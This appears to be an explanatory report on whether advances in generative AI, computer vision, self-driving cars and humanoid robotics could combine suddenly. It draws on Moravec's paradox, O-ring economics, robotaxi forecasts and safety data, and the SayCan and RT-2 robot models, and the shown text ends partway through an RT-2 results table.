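# Could generative AI, computer vision, self-driving and humanoid robotics combine in a sudden advance?

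## The claim, and what a sudden combination would mean

Generative AI, computer vision, self-driving vehicles and humanoid robotics all bear on whether machines could soon do most human work. Some researchers and forecasters expect advances in these four fields to combine within a short period and make most cognitive and physical work automatable. Others expect the slowest part, which might be touch, reliability or factory capacity, to delay this for decades. A machine that can do general work is a compound milestone, meaning one that needs several separate capabilities at the same time. A forecast therefore depends on how those capabilities relate to one another as well as how fast each improves.

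Generative AI contributes planning and language. Its main product is the foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then use or adapt for many tasks. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns by predicting text. A user can ask one how to clear a kitchen table and get a sensible list of steps, but other software has to turn those steps into motion.

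Computer vision contributes the ability to tell which objects are in view, where they are and what is happening to them. The field has already had one sudden advance, around 2012 and 2013, when object recognition improved sharply after researchers began to run deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) on graphics processors. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that the ideas dated largely from the 1980s.

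Self-driving vehicles contribute real-time control in public spaces. A car has to react within a fraction of a second among people who behave unpredictably, and it cannot pause in the middle of a junction. Because mistakes can kill, the field also had to take reliability seriously earlier than the others did. Reliability here means the share of attempts, or of operating time, without a failure that needs human help.

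Humanoid robotics contributes a body with hands, in roughly the shape that buildings and tools are designed for. A robot's policy is the software that turns its sensor readings into movements. Engineers once wrote policies by hand but now increasingly train them, often on recordings of teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Companies also use teleoperation simply to get work done. The most important quality of a trained policy is transfer, the ability to do a task with objects, in places or on robots that were absent from the training data. Without transfer, a policy might fold only one shirt on one laboratory table, which is of very little use.

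### The argument, premise by premise

Eric Jang made the case briefly in a March 2024 essay. He was then leading AI work at 1X Technologies, a maker of humanoid robots, so he had a stake in the answer. He starts with the fact that a robot can never be sure what its next action will do, and he expects other AI software to face the same uncertainty as it starts to handle customer support or order rides. He then lists problems that robot engineers and language-model engineers share: storing and searching huge logs, recognizing when a model can't handle a situation, predicting the consequences of an action, and building systems that improve from their own experience. He reasons that if the problems are the same, general AI with and without a body should arrive at roughly the same time. He adds that the hardware is ready, that the remaining pieces exist in research papers from the previous ten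 years, and that robotics could have an overnight success like ChatGPT's.

Bradd Libby of RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, begins *Cheaper, Faster, Better* with Carl Benz's motor car of 1885, which joined an engine to tubes, spoked wheels and a chain drive that bicycle makers already used. He sees batteries, cameras, laser rangefinders, motors, 3D printing and AI combining in the same way now, with progress in each speeding up the rest.

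With the unstated steps filled in, the combined argument runs like this:

1. A machine that can do most work needs planning and language, perception, real-time control and a capable body.
2. The unsolved problems in these fields are largely the same, so a method that works in one will soon work in the others.
3. The physical parts are good enough already, or are improving and getting cheaper fast enough not to cause delay.
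4. Each advance speeds up the others.
5. Therefore all the capabilities will reach a useful level at about the same time.
6. Machines that combine them will be so much better than the alternatives that production and adoption will follow quickly.

Jang makes the claim about shared problems, and Libby makes the one about feedback loops. The confidence about adoption comes from RethinkX as a whole, whose *Beyond Labor* calls the disruption of labour by humanoid robots inevitable.

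Jang's list of shared problems covers less than it first seems to. He says most AI companies will never have to think about motors, electromagnetic interference or the danger of fast-moving limbs. Even within his list, the two fields sometimes have opposite problems, since he describes robot engineers with more raw video than they can use and language-model engineers who are short of text. For everything outside the list, he relies on his claim that the hardware is ready, and he gives little support for it.

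Libby's example is also a problem for his argument. Benz had all the parts working together in 1885 but, by Libby's account, sold only about 25 cars, because two-thirds of a horsepower was little better than a horse. Ford's Model T, which had 20 horsepower and sold 15 million, came some 20 years later. The history supports the idea that a new machine can come from old parts, but gives no reason to expect people to buy it soon afterwards.

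### Moravec's paradox

The oldest reason to doubt that all the capabilities will arrive together comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in 1988 that computers had reached adult level at draughts and intelligence tests with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child remained difficult or impossible for them. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving for perhaps a billion years, whereas abstract thought is a recent ability that feels hard only because people are bad at it. Moravec (2000) concluded in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that if computers soon automated most information work, people would still do the construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

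Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, keeps the evolutionary explanation but proposes a different mechanism. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so evolution could not have written skills into the brain directly and could only have tuned its layout and way of learning. That tuning would have gone furthest for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as perception and movement, but not mathematics. As a rough test, Erdil suggests that automation should come early for tasks where the best people far outperform the median person after equal training, and late for tasks where nearly everyone is about equally good. He therefore expects research, software engineering and digital art to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, though he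 acknowledges how speculative this is.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are easier for people tend to be harder for machines. He thinks AI researchers see this pattern because they only look at tasks that interest them. Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but nobody brings up such cases. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after the field improved sharply in 2012. He concludes that it is a mistake to take comfort in the supposed difficulty of robotics.

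This seems right as an objection to the paradox as a general law. It weakens Erdil's narrower forecast less, because the combination argument depends on only two groups of tasks, language and dexterity, and language did come first. Neither version of the paradox gives the length of the gap. Vision lagged for decades, then caught up within a few years once there was suitable hardware to run ideas that were already old.

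### Four things that could be sudden

A change is sudden if it is much faster than the earlier trend on a stated measure. People in this debate have at least four measures in mind.

An advance could be sudden in four senses. The first is capability, meaning what a system can do in a test. Object recognition advanced suddenly in this sense in 2012. The second is usefulness, meaning how much of a job a machine can take over without a person standing by to help. Usefulness can stay near zero for years while test scores climb. The third is production, the number of machines that factories make in a year, and the fourth is adoption, the share of an economy's work that machines actually do. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the extreme case in production an "industrial explosion", in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves.

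Robots' capabilities can improve faster than adoption spreads, for physical reasons. In an afternoon, a company can send an improved control policy to every robot it has already built, but it has to manufacture an improved hand. Narayanan accepts that a robotics breakthrough could happen tomorrow but still expects slow adoption, citing the 40 years that electric power took to replace steam in factories. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, is more sceptical about capability but agrees about adoption. He argues that physical systems take decades to deploy at scale, even when they need no new infrastructure. Both positions are compatible with a sudden jump in what robots can do in a laboratory, but they conflict with RethinkX's view of how quickly adoption would follow.

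### The odds of four advances together

Suppose each of the four advances has a 50% chance of arriving by some date. If they are independent, like four coin tosses, the chance of all four arriving is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all arrive or none does, the chance is 50%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probability of each advance and still differ by a factor of eight on the probability of all four.

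The truth presumably lies in between. Suppose the four advances share one cause, such as continued growth in computing power, which has a 50% chance of holding up. If it holds up, each advance has an 80% chance; if it fails, each has a 20% chance. Each advance on its own still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all four is now about 21%. Once three of the advances have arrived, the chance of the fourth rises to 79%, whereas it would stay at 50% if the advances were independent.

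The four fields are clearly connected. Brooks thinks the excitement about both generative AI and humanoids is overblown, but notes that they share deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), tens of billions of dollars from the same large technology companies, and a dependence on computing that has helped make the chip designer Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world. Shared funding can also make them fail together. If investors lost faith in language models, funding for robot start-ups would probably fall within months.

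The connection is weakest in data. Generative AI could draw on existing writing and video, whereas Brooks notes that humanoid companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks and record them. He doubts these recordings contain what matters most, since nobody collects rich data on touch or on how people respond to the forces they feel in their fingers. Spillovers between tasks may help for a while. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data both improves the tasks machines already do and opens up new ones. In their model, the pattern of spillovers shapes the pace of automation in the short run, but automation is always slow in the long run, even where it eventually reaches everything.

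Hardware divides in a similar way. Libby points to laser rangefinders, which cost tens of thousands of dollars in the early 2010s and which Apple later put in its devices. Brooks replies, in effect, that electronics can improve this way but motors cannot. Chip makers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times, a factor of roughly four million, and still read a 0 or a 1. A motor that lifts a real load might shrink by a factor of four at best. Both can be right, because cameras and sensors get cheaper the way computer chips do, while arms and hands mostly do not.

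However strongly the advances are correlated, their combination cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. If dexterous hands have a 10% chance of arriving by the chosen date, the combination has at most a 10% chance, even if the other three advances are certain. The combination is complete when the last advance arrives, even if the others arrived many years earlier, so premise 5 is stronger than a sudden combination requires.

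### How steady progress can look sudden

Something similar happens within a single task. Suppose a robot has to get 20 steps right in a row to load a dishwasher. At 90% success per step, it finishes 12% of its attempts (0.9^20). At 99% per step it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
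| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An engineer who tracks the failure rate per step sees steady progress, with failures falling tenfold from one row to the next, while the dishwasher's owner sees a useless machine become one that mostly works. The jump comes later for longer tasks. At 99% success per step, the 20-step job is fairly dependable, but the 100-step job still fails more often than not.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot cannot recover from them. If the robot notices every failed step and can try once more with the same odds, success per step rises from 90% to 99%, and success on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%, with no improvement in skill. A second try helps when a fork slips back into the sink, but not when a plate breaks on the floor.

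Economists have found thresholds of this kind in firms' decisions. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a firm that can assign each step of a process to a person, assign it to AI and have a person check the result, or include it in a chain of AI steps where a person checks only the final output. Checking takes the same effort for a long chain as for a short one, so the firm gains by adding steps, but each added step lowers the chance that the final output is right. While AI quality is low, improvements change little. Past some threshold, longer chains become worthwhile, and the firm's best arrangement changes abruptly even though AI quality has risen smoothly.

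The evidence comes from US occupational data and records of AI use. Steps that AI performs sit next to one another far more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps. This fits the idea of chains but does not directly show an abrupt switch, and the records cover use of a language model, not robots.

Adoption is also lumpy in other models, for different reasons. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. This changes the return on automating those tasks too, so firms may adopt automation in bundles even though machine quality improves smoothly. In *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, workers keep doing some automatable tasks because the practice makes them better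 at the others. Automating the first few tasks in a related cluster therefore adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds more.

### One weak step

The same multiplication supports the opposite expectation. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) studied production processes in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The title refers to the seals that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger, one component among thousands. Kremer gives each task a quality q, the expected share of the product's full value that remains after someone performs the task, and makes expected output proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

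Suppose four tasks represent the four fields, with three at 0.99 and the hands at 0.5. The product is 0.49. Perfecting the three good tasks raises it only to 0.50, while bringing the hands up to 0.99 raises it to 0.96. Years of progress in language and vision could therefore add almost nothing to useful physical work, and then one improvement in hands could nearly double it. In Kremer's version, which concerns hiring, the firms that bid most for a skilled worker in the last post are those with skilled workers in all the others.

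His model also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. This applies only partly to robots. A second camera can compensate for a poor first one, and a remote operator can take over a step that the machine keeps failing. Production can then continue, at the cost of the operator's wages.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, apply the idea to the whole economy under the name of weak links. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines performed tasks worth a share s of GDP with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, output would grow by the factor

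(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

They set σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. They report that infinite productivity in all cognitive work would then raise GDP by just 18%, though the formula gives 19%. If the formula covers all labour, which receives about two-thirds of GDP, the gain is 60%. Physical work adds more to GDP than cognitive work did because its gain comes second.

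The gain from cognitive work alone is 50% if σ is 0.5, but output more than triples if σ is 0.75. In defence of a low value, Jones and Tonetti observe that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if other tasks were the constraint. But the evidence comes from machines that complement people, and a robot that could replace a person at nearly everything might have a different effect.

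The authors also simulate the future. If machines improve as they have across private business, average income in 2060 is only 13% above the level that constant growth would give. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. In both versions, growth explodes only after the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026) sets a slightly looser condition in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that the vast majority of weak links must go before growth accelerates. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier draft of the simulations, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

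Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Both tasks require a body that can work somewhere it has never been, so a language model in a data centre could not complete them alone.

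## Self-driving cars: twenty years of forecasts and results

Self-driving was the first large attempt to combine computer vision, machine learning and real-time control in a machine that works among the public. These technologies first worked together over a long distance in 2005. Since then, people have made many forecasts of the date when self-driving cars would be useful, and we can now check most of them.

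DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the modern effort with three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered a little over 7 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Stanley's lasers could pick out smooth ground only near the car. As the car drove, its software learned what that ground looked like through a camera and then found more of it further ahead, which let the car go faster. In 2007, six teams finished a race on the streets of a closed air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles but met no pedestrians.

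Capability advanced suddenly, from 7 miles to 132 in about 19 months, but a useful service took much longer. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started a project in 2009. Brooks rode in one of its cars on public roads in April 2012. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. Google's project, which became Waymo, did not open driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area until October 2020, 13 years after the last DARPA race.

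### Five forecasts

In *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) looked back at his own forecast, and Brooks discussed two forecasts that were current in 2019 in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. The table lists these three forecasts with a remark by Google co-founder Sergey Brin and an announcement by Ford.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from April 2017; public driverless rides began in October 2020 |
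| April 2016 | Paul Christiano, AI researcher: 60% chance of self-driving ride services in 10 US cities by July 2023 | Waymo passed ten between February and September 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021 | Ford withdrew from the project in 2022 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla: a million cars able to drive themselves the next year | Tesla's count of driverless service miles starts in January 2026 |
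| May 2019 | Chris Urmson, former leader of Google's project: driverless cars will join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years | Still open |

Whether Brin was right depends on whether a ride with a safety driver counts. Musk's forecast has no such ambiguity, and he has made others like it. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, recalls that Musk promised Tesla's service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. At that point, Tesla had a monitored fleet in Austin and a limited service with human drivers around San Francisco.

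Christiano's forecast is more informative because he gave a probability, 50%, and bet on it about a dozen times. Many people were willing to bet against him, and almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high. Three people who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He therefore rejects the common story that experts were wildly optimistic, and blames that impression on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. He now thinks 30–40% would have been a fair estimate on the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

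His forecast of a little over seven years was off by about three. In July 2023 he gave a new median forecast of two and a half years, or January 2026, for driverless rides in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. That forecast missed by months. Waymo was in six metropolitan areas in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By early September it was in 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

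### Why 99% was not enough

Most miles are easy to drive, and a car that handles them well can still fail in a situation its engineers never thought of. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

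Karpathy used self-driving as a case study for general AI in a January 2024 essay and discussed it again with Patel in October 2025. He describes the work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine, starting with 99%, takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have severe consequences, which he says includes both driving and production software.

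Suppose a car drives 99% of miles without an error, or makes one error every 100 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the roads it uses have 3.77 crashes with an injury per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. If every error caused a crash with an injury, the car's errors would have to become about 2,650 times rarer to match human drivers. That is about 3.4 more nines of reliability, since each nine makes errors ten times rarer and log₁₀ 2,650 is about 3.4. Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, 3.4 nines would take about six to nine years.

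The answer depends heavily on what share of errors hurt someone. If only one in a hundred did, the car would need 1.4 more nines of reliability and could be ready in two and a half to three and a half years. A car that can slow down and stop safely when it can't handle a situation is therefore much closer to being ready than one that makes the same number of errors at full speed.

The company also has to show that its car is safe. Suppose human drivers have λ crashes of a given kind per million miles, and the car is equally dangerous. The chance that it drives n million miles without such a crash is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ, so a company needs at least 3/λ million crash-free miles before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The first two rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers, and the third is roughly the US average for deaths.

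| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | about 0.012 | about 250 million |

A car that is safer than human drivers but not perfect needs more miles to show this. If it has serious crashes half as often as people do, the company has to drive it about 57 million miles. Over that distance, we would expect human drivers to have 12 serious crashes and the car to have 6. A car only as safe as a human driver would have 6 or fewer less than 5% of the time. Strictly, the company should also restart the count after any large change to the software.

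Tesla's first safety figures illustrate the problem. The company reported no injuries in about 3.1 million driverless miles between January and October 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) cites Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. A car only as safe as a human driver would almost never have a clean record by luck if that estimate is right. But at the human rate Waymo uses for serious injuries, drivers would have had only 0.65 such crashes, and the same car would have none about half the time.

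The comparison with human drivers may also make Tesla look safer than it is. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) points out that the total leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor, and that Tesla limits its commercial rides to low-speed streets. The crashes it describes are minor but odd. In one, a Tesla drove into a large water-filled pothole in a car park. In another, a car carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

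### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may not be fair. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune in February 2026, argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

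Some independent evidence has since come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and gives a rate 68% below that of human drivers across four cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer crashes with an injury. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they count different crashes, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes are counted.

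Growth has been fast but uneven. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article described a million a week as likely by early 2026 if that growth rate continued, but the figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000. The doubling time had increased from about 5 months to about 15.

California's regulator collects more detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above April's peak. Ridership had dropped over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its cars drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard offers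 several possible reasons, including that the fleet had grown faster than demand.

His figures also help check one of Karpathy's doubts. Karpathy told Patel that companies had not really removed the driver but had only moved people out of passengers' sight, though he admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system worked. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 206 miles. If those stops are spread evenly, an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of one, so only about 98% of rides finish without human help. The rate per mile did not improve from the previous quarter. Waymo could still open to the public because a stopped car that needs advice is usually a nuisance rather than a danger.

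Waymo's fleet remains small and concentrated. Bloomberg's estimates, relayed by Herger, add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than 2,600 of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Several of the newest cities have only a few dozen each, so counting cities overstates the expansion.

Tesla's self-driving service is much smaller than Waymo's and is growing faster. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car, and Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly the first 500,000 miles, or about one every 55,000. The fleet had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July 2026 and one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The total passed 3.1 million in mid-October. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September.

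Tesla does lead Waymo on one official list, the Texas register of automated vehicles. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026) reports that the register had 1,556 Teslas on 25 November, against 1,321 Waymos eight days earlier. More than half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals. But a registered car may not be carrying riders, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Public Cybercab rides started in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

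China has services on a similar scale. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week for its Apollo Go service in October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, said it ended 2025 with more than 1,000 cars.

### From separate modules to one network

For most of this history, engineers divided driving software into modules. A perception module turned camera, laser and radar readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimated where each object would go next. A planning module, often with many hand-written rules, chose a path, and a controller steered along it. When the car made a mistake, engineers could find the module responsible and fix it. But each module passed on only the information its designers had chosen to include. A planner that received only a pedestrian's position and speed, for example, could not take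 into account that she was looking at her phone.

An end-to-end network is a single trained system that turns sensor readings into a path for the car. Developers give it recordings of human driving, compare its path with the one the driver took, and adjust every layer to reduce the difference. The early layers can then keep whatever details help in choosing a path. Tesla moved its customers' cars to such a network in early 2024, with version 12 of its software. The disadvantage is that engineers can no longer correct a mistake by rewriting a rule. They have to train the network on more examples of the situation, either recorded or artificially generated.

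Some developers now start from a vision-language model, a foundation model trained on images and text, hoping it will already recognize a flooded road or a person waving traffic back. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, a driving model built on Google's Gemini that takes camera images and writes out the planned path as text. It did well on standard tests, but it could process only a few frames at a time, used no laser or radar data, and needed a lot of computing power. The need for computing power is a more serious problem in a car than in a data centre, because the car has to run the model on its own chip and battery. Tesla has nonetheless made version 15 of its software roughly ten times larger than earlier versions, according to Teslarati.

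Patel put the optimistic case to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade of delay in self-driving was spent developing robust perception and common sense, which foundation models now provide without separate development. Using AI in a new field might then be more like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure he agreed. He thought that language models generalize better than earlier driving software but still make many mistakes, and that nobody knows how much of the development work they remove.

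The timing of Waymo's expansion fits the optimistic case. The company took more than five years to expand from one metropolitan area to six, then about seven months to reach 13. In October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas in one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla first drove without monitors in January 2026 and had a service in eight cities by late November.

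Timing is weak evidence, though, because Waymo also had more cars and more permits by then. Tesla's history is evidence against giving the new networks most of the credit. It adopted an end-to-end network in early 2024 but needed about two more years to run a driverless service. Waymo had already been giving driverless rides for years, using laser sensors and detailed maps. The new models may well have made each additional city cheaper to open, but they cannot explain how driverless service first became possible. A better test would compare the local data and engineering that each new city needed before and after the switch to the new models.

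### From cars to humanoids

Tesla expects its driving software to help with far more than driving. When Musk announced the humanoid robot Optimus in August 2021, he argued that Tesla's cars were already robots on wheels and that it made sense to put the same technology into a human form. His reasoning applies premise 2 of the combined argument within one company.

Much of the claim is plausible. A car and a humanoid both have to build a three-dimensional picture from cameras, track their own position and predict where nearby people will move, and they have to do it quickly on an onboard computer. Tesla can also reuse its chips, training computers and tools for finding rare failures in enormous logs. A humanoid walking across a factory floor faces a problem fairly similar to that of a slow car.

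Grasping has much less in common with driving. Drivers try not to touch anything, so road data contains almost no examples of useful contact. A robot cannot learn from car video how hard to squeeze a paper cup or how a wet plate starts to slip. A car's controls are also limited to steering and speed, while a robot hand may have a dozen or more joints that must move together to handle an object that also moves.

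Self-driving cars and humanoid robots also differ in their supply of data. Tesla's cars record what customers do with the wheel and pedals, so ordinary driving produces examples to learn from. Nobody collects comparable data on touch, as Brooks pointed out. Road data should therefore help Optimus get around a building, but it offers little help with picking things up.

Christiano argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver must not fail in the rare eventful ones. He thinks it is a mistake to expect reliability to delay most other work as much. A robot may therefore not need to be as reliable as a self-driving car to fold laundry, though it would need to come much closer to carry a pan of hot oil past a child.

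### Slow, or slow and then fast

Karpathy sees self-driving as a slow technology that is still unfinished. He dates its start to a self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon in 1986 and says it will be finished when people no longer need driving licences. He told Patel that Waymo had so few cars because they were not yet economical. Waymo has grown since then, but a few thousand robotaxis are still a tiny fraction of the more than 200 million vehicles on American roads. On this view, the DARPA races are a warning about robot demonstrations, because a combination of technologies that worked in 2007 had replaced very little human driving almost 20 years later.

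Others see a threshold at the point where a company can remove the safety driver. Until then, a car saves no labour, however much its error rate improves. After that, each car can earn fares all day without a driver. Waymo's 25-fold growth in two years and its quick spread to new cities in 2026 fit this account. Extrapolating from the number of driverless rides in 2019 would have missed this growth.

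The second reading describes usefulness well but adoption less convincingly. Waymo's growth slowed well before it saturated even its oldest markets, and in California its cars and miles have recently grown faster than its rides. Tesla's driverless miles rose about eightfold in 12 weeks, but from a very low base. A robotaxi company that has passed the safety threshold still has to build cars, obtain permits and find passengers.

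Christiano is wary of applying the delay in self-driving directly to AI in general. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would match the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts by July 2033, about the same probability he thinks he should have given self-driving in 2016. But people who worked on self-driving cars considered 30% too high, whereas the AI researchers whose judgement he most respected tended to think it was too low.

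## Robot models built on language models

Road video contains almost nothing about how to pick things up, so since 2022 many robot developers have built on models that other teams had trained on text and images from the web. Their results are the most direct test of premise 2, because they show which parts of the progress in language and vision carry over to physical action.

### A language model that chooses the steps

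In 2022 a team at Google connected a large language model to a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) calls the system SayCan. The language model only chose the steps, while separate policies that the team had trained on robot data controlled the robot's movements.

A language model on its own tends to suggest steps that the robot can't take. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. SayCan avoids this by restricting the choice to a list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a sensible next step, and a second network estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at it right now. The robot performs the skill with the highest product of these two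 probabilities, and the process repeats until the best option is "done".

Suppose someone asks for an apple, and the language model gives "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If no apple is in view, the robot might have a 5% chance of picking one up and a 90% chance of finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.03 for picking up an apple and 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for an apple first.

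The team tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose the right steps for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%.

The same robot also ran with a smaller language model, FLAN, in place of PaLM, and completed 61% of the instructions instead of 74%. Nothing else changed, so the whole difference came from the language model. This supports premise 4, that an advance in one field speeds up another.

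But a better planner helps only if the robot can carry out the plan. When the team added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Even a perfect language model would not have raised that completion rate.

### Movements written as text

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the division between planner and policy. It introduced the term vision-language-action model (VLA) for a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

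The researchers started with vision-language models that could already answer written questions about pictures. The largest had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For robot data, they used about 130,000 demonstrations that an earlier Google project had collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each demonstration came with a short instruction, such as to pick up a can or open a drawer.

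The team then turned movement into something a language model could write by describing each movement with eight whole numbers. One indicated whether the robot should stop, three gave the change in the gripper's position, three gave the change in its angle, and one set how far it should open. For every quantity except the stop signal, the software divided the range into 256 equal bins and recorded the bin number. A movement became a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The model treated these numbers as tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write.

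The team then trained the model on a mixture of robot demonstrations and its original web data, roughly half of each for the largest model. They kept the web data because training on robot data alone could make the model lose some of what it had learned. While the robot was running, the model received an image and an instruction and wrote eight numbers, which software converted back into a movement. The camera then supplied a new image. The largest model was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second.

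The team compared RT-2 with several alternatives over about 6,000 trials. The most useful comparison is with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same demonstrations but not built on a vision-language model.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% |
| The harder unfamiliar rooms alone | 14% | 35% |
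| Instructions that need knowledge absent from the robot data | 17% | 60% |

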